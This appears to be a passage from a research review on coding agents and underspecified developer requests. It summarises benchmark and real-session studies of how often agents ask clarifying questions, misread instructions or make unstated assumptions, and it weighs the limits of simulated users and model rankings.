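In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring that rate. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in 20,574 real sessions where a developer's pushback revealed a problem, and to label the causes. An underspecified instruction was a cause of 15.4% of the episodes. The share was 17.7% in code editors and 11.2% in command-line tools. Failure to follow a clear instruction was much more common, at 36.5%. In another 26.9%, the cause was unclear from the log.

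Missing details mattered most when the agent misread what the developer wanted, which happened in 27% of episodes. In 44% of those, the developer had left out an important detail. One developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages, but got a list that kept loading as the user scrolled.

The 15.4% figure is approximate. Two researchers labelling causes independently agreed on 65% of a sample, and the model matched their final labels on 72%. More importantly, the study includes only problems that developers complained about. It misses cases where a developer fixes the agent's code without comment, or where the agent makes an unstated assumption that nobody notices. The same limitation applies to the finding that developers lost only effort or trust in 90.5% of episodes, since they had caught these problems.

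### Replaying recorded sessions

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turned recorded coding sessions into tests in *SWE-Together*. From 11,260 sessions, they kept 109 that had recoverable code, a clear goal and a result they could check. A simulated user is given the original user's later requests and the conditions that prompted them, and speaks only when the work of the agent being tested meets those conditions.

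Besides the final code, the benchmark scores how much correction each agent needed. An explicit correction counts as 1 and a hint as 0.2. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 63% of attempts with an average correction score of 1.38, while MiniMax-2.7 succeeded in 40% with a score of 2.17. Across seven models, those that succeeded more often tended to need less correction (correlation of −0.92).

Stronger agents therefore seem to need less steering, although some of this is unavoidable because an agent that makes more mistakes gives the user more to correct. The score also combines wrong guesses about missing details with ordinary bugs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark includes few ambiguous or open-ended tasks, where missing details should matter most.

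Four annotators compared pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, to test how realistic the simulated user was. They mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgments, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a simulated user that sounds real can still respond differently from the person it represents.

In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) looked for such differences in 89 recorded sessions. In 96% of replays with SWE-Together's simulator, the simulated user at least once accepted the work or told the agent to continue, without steering it. This mostly happened when the new agent did something the original agent hadn't and no recorded message fitted. A new silent assumption is likely to create that situation, and a real user might have objected to the assumption. SWE-Together therefore probably undercounts the corrections that such assumptions would prompt.

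Its simulated user also can't interrupt an agent while it works. Real users often interrupt just as the agent finishes a plan, when a wrong assumption is still easy to fix. In *SWE-chat*, finishing a plan was the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns but made up only 0.1% of all its actions.

### Requirements disclosed in stages

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) takes 75 complete benchmark tasks and has a simulated user reveal the requirements one at a time. The user, modelled on the exacting developers in *SWE-chat*, opens with a vague request and inspects the agent's files after each message. The agent commits a new version after each round of feedback.

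The best models solved about half the tasks when they had the full description from the start, but only about a quarter when they had to work with the exacting user, which also made them two to three and a half times as expensive to run. The researchers also tested a neutral user, who tended to give all the requirements at once. The table shows the share of tasks solved, with Claude Opus 4.7 playing the exacting user.

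| Model | Full description, no user | Neutral user | Exacting user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% |

Raghavendra and colleagues emphasise the gap between the first and last columns, which averages 15 points, but 12 of those points were already lost with the neutral user, before the user became exacting. Gradual disclosure therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for the drop. The neutral user may have left out or reworded details that the tests depended on, or the routine of plans, approvals and commits may have distracted the agents. With 75 tasks, differences of a few points could also be due to chance.

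The causes of failure suggest that asking would have prevented only some of the failures. GPT-5.5 labelled the causes of 287 failed runs, giving some runs more than one label. Bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. Misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up about 14%, close to the 15.4% in real sessions, although the two studies define their categories differently. About 12% were for requirements the simulated user never mentioned, which is a fault in the test.

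The simulated user may also be too demanding. When Kim and colleagues adapted it to recorded sessions, in 70% of replays it asked for something the real user never requested, and in 53% it made a request earlier than the real user did. Simulating the user with GPT-5.5 instead of Opus 4.7 raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 22.7% to 30.7%, a bigger difference than that between the neutral and exacting users.

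### Comparisons with human developers

Low asking rates would be easier to judge if human developers had attempted the same incomplete tasks. Vijayvargiya and colleagues write that developers who lack information start a clarifying conversation, but their experiment compared only language models. Human developers also make assumptions without saying so, so an agent that fails to notice half the missing details could be better or worse than a typical engineer.

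The conversations behind SWE-Clar allow an indirect comparison between freelancers and agents. In those freelance jobs, most of the requirements missing from the initial request came up early. This fits the advice to ask before coding, but clients may have volunteered some of the information, so it doesn't show how many gaps the freelancers noticed. Li and colleagues also note that the timestamps don't reveal when the freelancers started coding. The agents had to finish asking questions before they started, so the two groups worked under different conditions.

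A fair comparison would give developers and agents the same shortened requests, the same code and the same person to question. It would also use projects the developers don't know, since an engineer who has worked at a company for years knows many details that requests leave out.

### Which results are likely to carry over

Agents' tendency to proceed without asking probably carries over to real coding sessions. It appears in tests that don't encourage questions and in *SWE-chat*, and even by Anthropic's higher figures, agents ask no question in most turns. High asking rates from tests that require questions are much less likely to carry over, unless users or harnesses give similar instructions.

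Missing details also cause trouble in real sessions, but they probably ruin the result less often than in tests. Researchers choose missing details that matter, and HiL-Bench uses only those that an agent can't guess or find. In real sessions, many gaps are harmless, and a user who sees a wrong guess can correct it in the next message. Asking probably also helps less than it does in tests, because the benefit depends on how serious the gaps are and whether the user has the answers.

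The bias may be in the opposite direction for assumptions nobody notices. A benchmark has a hidden test for the missing requirement, so a wrong guess counts as a failure immediately. Without such a test, a company could spend months using an export that wrongly omits deactivated customers.

Model rankings are the least likely to carry over to real coding sessions, since they can change with the harness, the instructions and the user. When Kim and colleagues replayed 58 recorded tasks with five newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the best model depended on whether users gave details at the start or raised them during the work. In another study, 16 developers reviewed simulated replays of their own sessions with three agents, and 14 of them changed their ranking of the agents.
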